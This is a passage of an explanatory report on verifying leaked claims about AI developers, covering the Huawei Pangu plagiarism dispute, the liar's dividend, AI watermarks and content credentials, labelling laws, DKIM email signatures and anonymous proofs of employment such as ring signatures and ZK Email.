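Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models with documented parents and 107 pairs of models from different families. It identified every parent and produced no false matches. The true false-match rate could still be almost 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which in a search of thousands of models would be enough to implicate dozens of innocent developers. They tested the tool's four measures together, so the results do not show how reliable HonestAGI's measure is alone. They also report no verdict on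 Pangu.

*SELF* (2025) measures different properties of the weights and also separates derived models from independent ones. Derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B were less than 21 units from their parents on its scale, while unrelated models were more than 34 units away. Even after heavy further training, no derivative reached the unrelated range. This makes HonestAGI's general idea more plausible, but someone would still need to apply such a method to Pangu.

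The correlation is a good reason to investigate Huawei's model, but it does not prove copying. Shared code and similar training methods might produce part of the resemblance. However, many pairs of Alibaba's own models are less alike than Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

### Huawei's denial and the employee's account

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had labelled this code correctly. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but the Internet Archive kept a copy.

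The next day someone who claimed to belong to the Pangu team posted a long account in Chinese. To prove their identity, hw-whistleblower (2025) named several lab directors in *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu") and described the teams' army-style names and work gatherings in Suzhou, where staff worked on Saturdays but got afternoon tea and, once, crayfish. Other Huawei employees could recognise or contradict such details, but most readers could not. At best, the details show that the writer knew the workplace, not that they knew how Huawei trained a particular model.

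The author said that one of Huawei's labs had built Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B and had used enough computing power to disguise this that it could have trained a similar model from scratch. The lab had supposedly also based an earlier model on Qwen 1.5 110B and a later one on DeepSeek-V3. But the author said their own team had honestly trained another large model, called 135B V3 internally. Someone who only wanted to damage Huawei would have had little reason to defend one of its models, so this passage is weak evidence that the author was a real employee.

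Part of the account came from colleagues, and the whistleblower would not use internal records as proof for fear of being caught by Huawei's security staff. They also conceded that HonestAGI's analysis might not be strong enough. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports that Huawei declined to comment on the account and that the whistleblower did not answer the South China Morning Post. Alibaba owns that newspaper, so a real Huawei employee might well have hesitated to reply.

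The employee and HonestAGI agree about Qwen2.5-14B, but this is weak corroboration because the employee wrote two days after the paper appeared. The employee's claims about other models would be more useful. They said that the earlier model had 82 layers, while the Huawei model it replaced had 107, and that Huawei had supplied the 82-layer model to outside customers. A customer with the weights could count the layers and compare them with Qwen's. A match would be good evidence of inside knowledge, because HonestAGI's paper did not discuss this model.

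The Huawei author, like the Llama 4 author, said they had asked the company to remove their name from technical reports. Outsiders could check this if a revised author list appeared, but a single missing name would also identify the source.

DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports that the argument resumed in 2026 when the head of Noah's Ark Lab left Huawei. AI researchers change jobs often, so his departure is hardly evidence about how Huawei trained the model.

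### Claims that can be tested without knowing the source

HonestAGI's calculation would give the same answer whether students, rivals of Huawei or people using invented names wrote the paper. zhangxinyue reports that one unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, while the paper lists six names. This discrepancy matters much less than it would if readers had to take the result on trust, because anyone can download both models and repeat the work. Mollick could likewise compare the two Mavericks without knowing who had written the forum post.

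Llama 4's weights could not show whether a manager at a meeting suggested using test sets, since the team might have ignored the suggestion. To confirm the claim, a reporter would need a witness or a record made at the time, and would then have to verify that witness or record.

A leak may contain both kinds of claim, and confirming one can make the other seem more certain than it is. If a better fingerprint showed that Pangu came from Qwen, it would contradict Huawei's denial, but it would not confirm the employee's allegations about who approved the copying or about senior managers ignoring complaints.

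An anonymous source can make a claim easier to test by including a prediction about something public. For example, an engineer might say that a released model will fail a particular kind of question, or that one of its layers has an unusual property nobody has reported. Outsiders could check this without learning the engineer's name. But if only three people knew about the property, the employer could narrow its search for the source to them.

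### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the advantage that well-known fakes give people accused on genuine evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults.

Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most participants read about it, while some in two of the experiments watched a video. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see a response from the politician or, in four of the experiments, no response. Some responses called the story false and stressed how hard it had become to know what was true. Others called it false and blamed political opponents. Participants then answered questions such as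 whether they would vote for the politician.

The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| Evidence and response | February 2021 (2,503 people) | November 2022 (4,432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Text; hard to know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text; opponents are to blame | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video; hard to know what is true | No significant effect | No significant effect |
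| Video; opponents are to blame | No significant effect | +0.14 |

The effects for text are moderate but could matter in a close election. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. This fell to 32–34% among people who read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. Such claims worked better than apologies and at least as well as simple denials.

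Schiff and colleagues suggest that people found video harder to dismiss, though the wording of the denials may also have contributed. Politicians accused on video had to claim that the video was a deepfake, while those accused in text only had to say that the story was false. The one positive result for video came just after the 2022 elections, when more people had heard of deepfakes and partisan feeling was probably stronger.

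A newer experiment did find an effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they falsely called the clip a deepfake, but 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

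The German experiment is not a direct replication, because no participant saw a politician stay silent. An apology for apparent drunkenness may have lowered the ratings by itself, which would make the lie look more effective than it was. Participants who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think someone had manipulated the clip, but in the researchers' analysis, this belief explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The experiment took place in early 2024, and listeners have since become more suspicious of genuine recordings, so the protection that video gave in 2021 may have weakened.

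Leaks about AI developers often consist of text or screenshots, which are closer to the written scandals than to the videos. Companies may still gain less from calling evidence fake than politicians do, because politicians have loyal voters looking for a reason to forgive them. The Meta and Huawei cases are not clear examples of a liar's dividend, because Al-Dahle and Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegations without calling the evidence an AI forgery, and nobody has shown that either denial was a lie. OpenAI's president was right to call the Super Bowl advertisement "fake news".

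### The records that only the company has

Meta and Huawei could settle these arguments much more easily than their accusers could. Meta has its lists of training data and its managers' messages. Huawei should have training logs and may have kept early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The first checkpoint should contain mostly random numbers if Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, or closely resemble Qwen if Huawei started from that model. An independent examiner with access to the original files could probably tell quickly which it was.

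A denial without such records is weak evidence. Suppose companies deny 95% of false accusations and 80% of true ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, so a denial lowers the chance that an accusation is true from 50% to 46%.

Now suppose that companies let an examiner inspect the original records after 30% of false accusations, and that only 1% of guilty companies pass such an inspection using forged records. Passing would lower the chance that the accusation is true from 50% to about 3%. Refusing or failing an inspection would instead raise it to about 59%. The rise is small because an innocent company may also refuse, to protect trade secrets or avoid further demands, and a guilty company can give the same reasons.

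Insiders cannot easily correct this imbalance because the records that would prove their claims belong to their employer. Copying those records may get an insider caught, as the Huawei author feared.

### The fake "Russian troll" error message

A hoax from 2024 shows how much outsiders can verify without the company's records. On 18 June, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from ChatGPT. It contained instructions in Russian to argue in support of Donald Trump and seemed to show that a Russian troll had run out of credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The original post received five reposts, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further.

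OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concluded that the message could not have come from its models and that someone had probably written it by hand. The text imitated JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, but broke the format's rules and got the model's name wrong.

Outsiders could have found both mistakes on the day of the post. Free software can check whether text is valid JSON, and OpenAI publishes the names of its models. A programmer could also have let a test account run out of credit and compared the real error message with the one on X. These checks would have shown that the message did not come directly from OpenAI. They would not have completely ruled out a real troll, because the troll's badly written program might have garbled a real error message before posting it.

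OpenAI could learn more because it had the customer's records. It found that the person behind the account had used its models to write earlier replies on X, on subjects from motorcycles to whether the world is flat, and had mostly told the models to be argumentative. The activity probably came from the United States. The account had posted AI-written arguments, but the Russian operator was invented. Outsiders could show that the error message was faulty, but they had to rely on OpenAI to learn who was probably behind it.

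## Content credentials and watermarks as tests of a leaked file

OpenAI could identify who was probably behind the fake error message because it had records of what the customer had generated. Reporters rarely see such records, but content credentials and watermarks put a little of the same information in the file itself, where an outsider can sometimes read it. Both are better at exposing AI-made fakes than at confirming that a leaked document is real.

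### How a content credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes the standard for content credentials. It has more than 300 members, and OpenAI sits on its steering committee. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, gives the example of someone taking a photograph with a camera that supports the standard. The process runs roughly as follows:

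1. The camera records statements about the photograph, such as the camera's model and how the picture came into being.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing a single pixel would give a completely different hash.
3. It lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate, like those that secure websites use, identifies the holder of the key.
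4. If the camera is online, it can add a time-stamp from an independent service, which shows that the file existed by then.
5. It stores the whole record in the image file.

The signer is usually the maker of the camera or software, and the person using it may not appear in the record at all.

When someone edits the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second record, which lists the original as the "parent" of the new file and describes changes such as cropping. The program also signs a new hash. The C2PA guidance for software makers explains how to record that an AI model generated the whole picture or filled in part of it.

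Software that reads the credential computes the file's hash again, compares it with the signed one, and checks that the signature matches the claim. It also checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list and was valid at the time of signing. If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the hashes will differ and the check will fail.

A failed check does not prove forgery. Social media sites routinely shrink and recompress pictures, which changes the data even when the picture looks the same, and many discard the credential altogether. A screenshot is a new file, so it starts without any record of the old one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists resizing, format changes and screenshots among the ordinary events that can break or remove a credential.

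C2PA offers an optional way to recover a lost credential. The software that creates a picture can store a copy of the credential in an online repository and hide an identifying number in the picture as a watermark. Anyone who later finds the picture without its credential can use the number to look up the copy. A repository can also search by the picture's general appearance, but this sometimes finds the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the two pictures.

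### Why a valid credential does not make a leak true

A valid credential shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. C2PA (2025) states that the check does not determine whether the recorded information is true. A camera would sign a photograph of a forged memo just as it would one of a real memo, and the record would correctly state that a camera took the picture.

The C2PA guidance warns that when a credential gives the time and place of a photograph, there may be no proof of either beyond "the Signer's good word". Someone who steals a signing key, or misuses a system that signs files for its users, can attach a valid credential to any file. Since 2025 C2PA has run a programme that checks the security of cameras and software, which should make this harder.

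A credential signed by an AI developer's own document system would be much better evidence for a leaked memo, because a forger would need the company's key. The guidance describes a similar system for insurers, in which staff could sign photographs of damage to help colleagues detect fraud. But a company would probably set this up for its own employees, and an outsider without its list of certificates would see only an unknown signer.

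Ordinary internal documents rarely carry a credential. Much of the software that creates credentials is for taking photographs, editing pictures or generating content with AI, and the standard supported plain-text files only from version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February. Leaks also often arrive as screenshots. If 98% of genuine memos and 99% of forged ones have no credential, a missing credential barely changes the odds that a memo is genuine.

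### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive some changes that destroy a credential. For images, Google's SynthID uses one neural network to add a pattern of slight changes across the picture that people cannot see, and a second network trained to recognise that pattern. The pattern often survives screenshots and compression, but heavy editing can make it too weak to detect.

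Credentials usually contain more detail than watermarks. A sample result in OpenAI's developer documentation lists the credential's issuer, the model that made the image and the time to the second. The same check found no watermark in the image. The time alone could expose a fake if, for instance, a source says they photographed a memo in March but the credential shows that a model generated the picture in July.

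A text watermark works through the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". The choice between them is normally made with a random number, but a watermarked model uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The result still looks random, but anyone with the key can count how often the word choices match it.

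Suppose, for simplicity, that the key splits the candidate words into two equal groups at each free choice, with a new split every time. The chosen word comes from the first group half the time in ordinary text and 75% of the time in watermarked text. In a passage with 200 free choices, about 100 of the chosen words would come from the first group in ordinary text and about 150 in watermarked text. Ordinary text would almost never reach 150 by chance. But in a passage with 10 free choices, ordinary text would have eight or more words from the first group about 5% of the time, so a high count would be weak evidence of a watermark.

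Watermark detection is therefore poorly suited to short leaked chat messages, and to computer code and lists of facts, where often only one word will do. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that practitioners also worry about false matches in repetitive code and configuration files. InfoQ describes watermarking as a slight bias toward certain words, but Anthropic explains that its version only replaces the source of the randomness used to choose words, so it should not make any word more common overall.

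### Which generators carry a mark

When the delivery-app hoaxer faked a badge in January 2026, SynthID could mainly identify images made with Google's own tools. It became much more useful on 19 May, when OpenAI began adding it to images from ChatGPT, Codex (its coding tool) and its API. OpenAI had been attaching content credentials to images since 2024. The table shows the situation as of late 2026.

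| Developer | Output with a mark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video, audio and Gemini's text | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | Images; audio since 31 July; text in the EU, announced on 5 October | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs |
| Nvidia and Kakao | Output from their AI tools that uses SynthID | Anyone, through Google's detector |
| Anthropic | Text from its current models and many older ones; credentials on supported image files | Anyone, for file credentials; reporters, fact-checkers and some others on request, for text |

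Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. InfoQ reports that Meta uses both credentials and its own watermark on images.

Each company's text watermark has its own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot tell whether ChatGPT wrote a memo. Some checkers also exclude whole types of file. OpenAI's tool cannot check videos, according to a guide for journalists from the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that OpenAI's measures do not address pictures from other companies' generators.

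### The Homeland Security memo

On 17 November 2026 a picture of what appeared to be an internal memo from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal law enforcement agency, circulated on X. The memo warned staff in Chicago that Apple's latest iPhone software listened to conversations by default and sent transcripts to Apple for advertising. It told them how to turn the feature off. Apple had an outage the same day, which may have helped the picture attract attention.

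Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) describes four checks that the fact-checking site ran the next day. Pangram rated the picture as very likely AI-generated, Sightengine gave a 98% likelihood that it contained AI, and ZeroGPT gave it a 1% chance of being authentic. Google's SynthID detector returned "made or edited with OpenAI".

The SynthID watermark is the best evidence of the four because OpenAI deliberately adds it to its images. Six months earlier, OpenAI's images had no such watermark, and Google's detector would have found nothing.

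The watermark showed that the picture was not an untouched photograph or scan, but it did not fully rule out that someone had used ChatGPT to clean up or retype a real memo. Lead Stories had asked the Department of Homeland Security and Apple for comment, but neither had replied when it published its verdict. Confirmation from the department that it had sent no such message would have largely ruled out a real memo.

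### When a genuine document carries a mark

An insider who asks ChatGPT to hide the names in a photograph of a real memo will normally get back a watermarked image, so the watermark on the Uber Eats badge did not by itself prove that the badge was fake. OpenAI says on its help page that a positive result does not show whether the content is accurate, who created it or why.

The same can happen with text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that a mark might appear even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated a person's writing. Anthropic explained two days later that light proofreading would often leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so if the self-described Huawei employee had used Claude to put their Chinese account into English, the English version would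 have carried a watermark throughout.

The table shows how much these innocent uses could matter. It assumes, for illustration, that 48% of fakes show a mark and that a file has a 50% chance of being genuine before the check.

| Share of genuine files that show a mark | Chance that a file with a mark is genuine | Chance that a file without a mark is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 66% |
| 1% | 2% | 66% |
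| 5% | 9% | 65% |
| 20% | 29% | 61% |

Nobody seems to have measured how many insiders edit leaked files with AI. Probably few do so with photographs and screenshots, so a mark of AI use on an image is normally strong evidence that it is fake. The share could be much higher for written accounts, and a Claude watermark in a supposed Anthropic memo would be unsurprising whether the memo was real or fake.

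A mark can also make a genuine leak look fake. Someone who wanted to discredit the leak could run a public image of it through an AI editor and circulate the new copy, which would test positive. Checking the earliest available version would avoid this mistake.

### Why a missing mark proves little

The table's 48% figure is based on the assumptions that 60% of forgers use a generator that adds a watermark and that 80% of those marks survive until someone checks the file. Then 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of fakes show a mark and 52% do not.

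If genuine files never show a mark, the likelihood ratio for a negative result is 1 / 0.52 = 1.9, so it only about doubles the odds that the file is genuine. A leak with a 20% chance of being genuine before the check would have a 32% chance afterwards.

Even this small gain depends on forgers continuing to use the most popular tools. Once forgers know that reporters check for watermarks, careful ones have good reason to choose a generator that doesn't add them. If only 20% of forgers still used a watermarking generator, 84% of fakes would show no mark, and a negative result would raise the odds that the file is genuine by just 19%.

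OpenAI's public checker gives no verdict when it finds nothing. The file may come from a model that predates the watermark, from an unsupported product or from another company, or the mark may have become too faint. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists similar reasons, including passages that are too short and some older models that do not mark text reliably under certain settings. A reporter under pressure could still easily read "no watermark found" as "not AI".

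### How credentials could expose a source

The details that make a credential convincing can also identify the person who made the file. Suppose 400 employees could open a memo, and one of them photographs it on a screen with a phone that attaches a signed record to each picture. If the record gives the time and the phone's model, the employer might find that 15 of the 400 were logged in at that moment and only two of those own that model. The employer would then have narrowed 400 possible sources to two, even though the file contains no name.

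*Identity Assertion*, an optional addition to the standard from CAWG, a group that develops C2PA extensions for creators, describes a "non-repudiable" link between a named person or organisation and a record. This means the signer cannot later plausibly deny having signed it. That is useful to a photographer who wants credit for a picture, but it could be disastrous for an anonymous source.

C2PA's designers answer that the whole system is opt-in and nobody has to include this information. Under an early version of the C2PA specification, the signer need not be a person, and the identity in a credential may be pseudonymous, completely anonymous or that of a device. The standard also lets people remove some sensitive details later.

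World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* argues that these protections are weaker in practice. Some recorded information cannot be redacted, and the makers of products that use the standard could override its privacy guidance. C2PA concedes in its own study of possible harms that redacted information may remain accessible and that governments might misuse the system. World Privacy Forum adds that readers may trust a file less because it has no credential. This would be unfair to a source who had removed the data for safety.

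C2PA has also softened its wording on creators' control. An earlier version of its specification stated that creators always control what information a file includes. Version 2.2, from May 2025, only "strongly encouraged" the makers of cameras and software to offer that control. The newer wording is more realistic because a standards body cannot guarantee how every product will behave.

SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials* reports that the software developer Tim Bray examined one of his own credentials and found a chain of statements leading from Adobe through LinkedIn and an identity-checking company to his government ID. Anyone who received the file could read this chain. Bray had presumably agreed to each check, so his case does not show that C2PA secretly names people, but an employee who had set up such an account for ordinary work might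 forget about it.

Removing the data may not be enough if a copy exists elsewhere. If a picture contains a watermark linked to an online repository, someone could use the watermark to retrieve an earlier record that still contains the removed details. The C2PA guidance acknowledges this risk and recommends that repositories let creators delete or hide their records.

Anthropic's text watermark is less risky in this way because it contains no information about the user or the conversation. But an insider who asks a chatbot to redact or translate a memo sends the memo to the company that runs the chatbot. If the memo is about that company, the company's records of the conversation could identify the insider much more directly than a watermark.

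A reporter who uploaded a leaked OpenAI memo to OpenAI's public checker would give OpenAI a copy, possibly before asking it for comment. Software on the reporter's own computer can read an embedded credential offline, but a SynthID check normally goes through a company's service, so the reporter has to decide whether the result is worth sharing the file with that company.

### Labelling laws in the EU, California and China

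Governments now require many AI companies to mark what their systems generate. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, with a transition period for systems already on the market. Wu and colleagues note that the European Commission published a code of practice for meeting these duties on 10 June and guidelines on 20 July. The code is voluntary. Anthropic signed it in July, and OpenAI announced its support in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026).

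The law's effect outside Europe varies by developer. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it cannot yet reliably limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI announced its text marking specifically for the EU, so text generated with ChatGPT in California may have no mark.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. In 2025 legislators moved its start date to 2 August 2026. It requires these companies to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and to offer a free public tool for detecting it. It does not cover text. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must not knowingly strip such data from files, among other duties. Cameras and phones first made for sale in California from 2028 must record the device's model and the time by default, but users will be able to switch this off. These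 records could help authenticate genuine photographs, but a source who doesn't want to reveal those details would have to remember to change the setting.

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on much of this content and hidden labels in the files' metadata, and they require online platforms to check for these labels. A provider may omit the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Those records could help the authorities trace a forger, but a reporter would be unlikely to see them.

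Open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to regulate. The EU exempts much open-source AI from the AI Act, but not from Article 50. A developer can build marking into the software it publishes, but people who run the model on their own computers control whether the software adds a mark. From 2027, California will bar download sites from knowingly offering generators that leave out the required disclosures. This could make unmarked models harder to find, but it will not affect copies people already have or sites beyond the state's reach.

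The laws will therefore probably mainly catch casual hoaxers who use a popular service without thinking about watermarks. The Uber Eats badge and the Homeland Security memo both carried a watermark that a free tool could find. A government or political contractor with more time could avoid services that add watermarks. None of these laws requires a company to sign its genuine internal memos, so a real insider still has no signature to show that a leaked memo is authentic.

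## Digital signatures and anonymous proofs of employment

Companies rarely digitally sign their memos, but many have mail servers that automatically sign their email. Anyone who later obtains a signed email can check whether it came from that company. Cryptographers have also found ways for a source to prove that they work somewhere without giving their name, and some of these methods reuse the email signatures.

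### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In RSA, which most email signatures use, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can work out those primes can calculate the private key.

For example, the primes 3 and 11 give a public key of 33 with an exponent of 3, and a private exponent of 7. To sign the number 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. To check the signature, a reader computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the signed number, so the signature is valid. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and the owner signs a hash of the message instead of the message itself.

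A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not who that person is. A real or false insider can create a new pair of keys in seconds, label it "OpenAI safety team" and sign a statement with it, so the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of employment. A key becomes evidence of employment only when someone the reporter trusts has linked it to the company.

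A source can still use a newly created key to sign later messages, which lets the reporter tell that they come from the same person, or at least from someone with the same key, even if the source has changed accounts.

### How DKIM signs an email

DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, is a system that engineers designed to stop spammers from forging the sender's address. It works as follows:

1. The company's mail server computes a hash of the email's body.
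2. The server adds a header containing this hash, the company's domain and often the time.
3. It hashes this header together with others, usually including the sender, recipient and subject, and signs the result with the company's private key.
4. The company publishes the matching public key in DNS, the public directory that computers use to look up internet domains.
5. The recipient's mail server, or anyone else who has the complete email, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

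If someone changes a word in the body, the body's hash no longer matches the one in the header. If they also change the hash in the header, the signature becomes invalid.

The server signs email for everyone at the company, so a valid signature identifies the domain more reliably than the person. Someone else may have used the sender's laptop. The company could also invent an email and sign it, since it holds the key.

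To check a signature, a reporter needs the original email file with all its headers, not a screenshot, printout or pasted text. Pressing "forward" usually creates a new email with a signature from the forwarder's server, so a source should save the original as a file. An email between two colleagues may have no signature, because it never leaves the company's mail system and no outside server has to check it.

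Chat messages, shared documents and internal dashboards normally have no signature that an outsider can check. Some services email people when a colleague mentions them in a chat or comments on a document, and those emails may carry the service's DKIM signature. If the notification quotes the comment, the signature shows that the service sent those words, but it does not authenticate the rest of the document.

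### Leaked emails that DKIM authenticated

In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails that hackers had stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Readers had good reason to doubt emails from such a dubious source. As the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *Ok Google* (2020), WikiLeaks showed a DKIM check result with each email. Passing the check proved that an email was authentic, because a forger would have needed the private key of the sender's mail provider.

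DKIM would be particularly useful for a leak that mixes real emails with forgeries, as the Macron leak did. A reporter who checks a sample by hand can miss the forgeries, but a computer can check every signature in seconds. Emails without a signature would still need other evidence, and signatures can't show whether the leaker left emails out.

The check also works years later. In 2020, people who had files that allegedly came from Hunter Biden's laptop gave the security researcher Rob Graham an email from 2015. Google had since stopped using the key that signed it, but other people had archived the public half of the key, so the signature could still be checked. It authenticated only that email and provided no direct evidence about the other files.

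### The case for making old emails deniable

Green thinks this permanence is a mistake. DKIM only has to work for the minutes or hours that an email takes to arrive, but the signature stays in the mailbox. A thief who breaks into an account today can prove to a newspaper or a blackmail victim that years-old emails are real. Users never asked for this, and it makes stolen email more valuable.

Green asked Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old email from any Gmail user, so a valid signature on an old email would prove almost nothing. The current key would remain secret, so signatures would still protect new emails against spammers. In *DKIM*, a software developer who writes as diziet (2023) released a free tool that replaces and publishes keys in this way for people who run their own mail servers. In *KeyForge*, Specter,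 Park and Green designed a new kind of email signature that other people can forge after a delay.

Some people object that DKIM has helped to authenticate politicians' emails. Green replies that a system that rewards theft will eventually hurt innocent people. Others point out that a hacker could record an email with a public time-stamping service before the key was published, which would prove that the signature predated publication. Green accepts this but considers it a much smaller problem than the years of signed email already in people's accounts.

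His argument is stronger for private mailboxes than for company ones. An employee of an AI developer might find a two-year-old email in which an executive overrules the safety team. If the company had published its old keys, the executive could call the email a forgery, and the signature would no longer prove it genuine. Publishing the keys would thus give deniability to the people who controlled them, among others. An insider could avoid this by having a reporter check and time-stamp an email while its key was still secret. A time-stamping service needs only a hash, so it would not have to see the text.

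### Ring signatures

A DKIM check can also expose the source. The signed headers usually include the recipient's address, so a reporter who publishes a complete email for readers to check may also reveal who leaked it. Removing the name invalidates the signature. Several methods let a source prove something about a signature or account without revealing their name.

The oldest of these schemes comes from *How to Leak a Secret*, a 2001 paper by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman. Its example is a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a story comes from inside the cabinet without revealing which member is talking. The source makes a "ring" from the public keys of all the members and signs the message with the source's own private key. The other members do not have to agree, or even know.

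With three members, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and Cleo as the source, it works roughly like this:

1. Cleo picks a random starting value v and random numbers for Ana and Ben.
2. She applies Ana's and Ben's public keys to their numbers, which gives her the values a and b. Anyone could do this.
3. She finds the one value c that makes this equation true: **E(c ⊕ E(b ⊕ E(a ⊕ v))) = v**. Here ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and E is an encryption step whose key is a hash of her message.
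4. She uses her private key to find the number that her public key turns into c. Nobody else can do this.
5. She publishes v, the three public keys and the three numbers.

A journalist applies the public keys to the numbers and checks that the calculation returns to v. Cleo's number looks just like the other two. In a ring of r people, nobody can use the signature alone to identify the signer with a better than 1 in r chance of being right, even with unlimited computing power.

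The calculation is also practical for a large company. With 2,048-bit keys, a ring signature covering 3,000 employees would take up about 1.6 megabytes. Finding the keys is harder, because every member of the ring must already have a public one. Some engineers publish keys on code-sharing sites, but most staff probably have none. The journalist must also confirm that each key belongs to the employee it is listed under, because a forger who can list their own key under an employee's name can produce a valid signature.

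### ZK Email

ZK Email uses DKIM signatures that companies already produce, so employees do not need keys of their own. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version. The source's computer checks the signature on a complete email and produces a zero-knowledge proof of a narrower statement, such as "I have an email with a valid signature from this domain, and its subject line contains these words." The email never has to leave the computer. If the revealed parts of two employees' emails are identical, nobody can tell from a proof which of the two emails it came from.

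Londhe and colleagues tested two proof systems on a recent MacBook. The first took 3.8 to 15.1 seconds to create a proof and 1.7 to 5.8 seconds to check one. The second took 6.9 to 33 seconds to create a proof but only about 0.2 seconds to check it. The paper's headline figures of 3.8 seconds and about 200 milliseconds come from different systems, though either system is fast enough for a newsroom. The second also requires someone to generate secret values in advance and then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

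The choice of statement to prove matters more than the speed of the proof. Anyone who has applied for a job at Anthropic or received a reply from its press office may have a signed email from its domain. A useful statement has to describe an email that outsiders would not have, such as an announcement the company sent to all its staff. Even then, an employee could have given the email to someone else.

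A website that tries to stop one source from posing as several people usually publishes a code derived from the email, so that a second proof from the same email produces the same code. This is dangerous because the employer probably has its own copy of the email. Londhe and colleagues acknowledge that a mail server with access to the text could link such a code to a particular user. They suggest using an encrypted email provider, but some of these providers change the body slightly, and then only the headers can support a proof.

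### StealthNote

StealthNote is a message board where people post anonymously as members of an organisation. When someone signs in with Google, Google returns a signed token containing their name, email address and employer's domain. According to *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025), the app adds a hash of the user's message to the token before Google signs it. The user's browser then creates a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed a token with this hash and domain. Other users see the message and the domain, while the name and email address stay in the browser.

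This ties the proof to one message, so nobody can attach it to a different claim. It also avoids the problem of the rejected job applicant, because the person must be able to sign in to a company account. But according to the software's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *StealthNote*, it covers only organisations that use Google Workspace, Google's paid service for employers.

The proof hides the user's name from readers but not from Google, which handles the sign-in. The employer's administrators may also be able to see which outside apps their staff have signed in to. If only one employee used StealthNote at 9:14 and an anonymous message from someone at the company appeared at 9:15, the employer could infer who wrote it without breaking the proof.

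### The tools that Harvard built with Psst

In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built three tools with Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers. Psst wanted to confirm that people worked where they said they did before storing their reports and matching them with other reports about the same company. It could not send a confirmation link to a work email address, because the employer could see it. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* explains how each tool avoids this.

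The first tool generates a random grocery list. The source sends the list from their work address to their personal one, then uploads the email. The tool checks the DKIM signature and the list. An old email from a colleague would fail because it would lack this list. If the tool picked 10 items from 100, there would be about 17 trillion possible lists.

To an employer, the email looks like a personal reminder to buy milk. But the tool's code is public, so a determined employer could study the format of its lists and search outgoing mail for similar ones. The source also uploads the whole email, which reveals their address to the server. A version that created a ZK Email proof on the source's own computer could avoid exposing the address.

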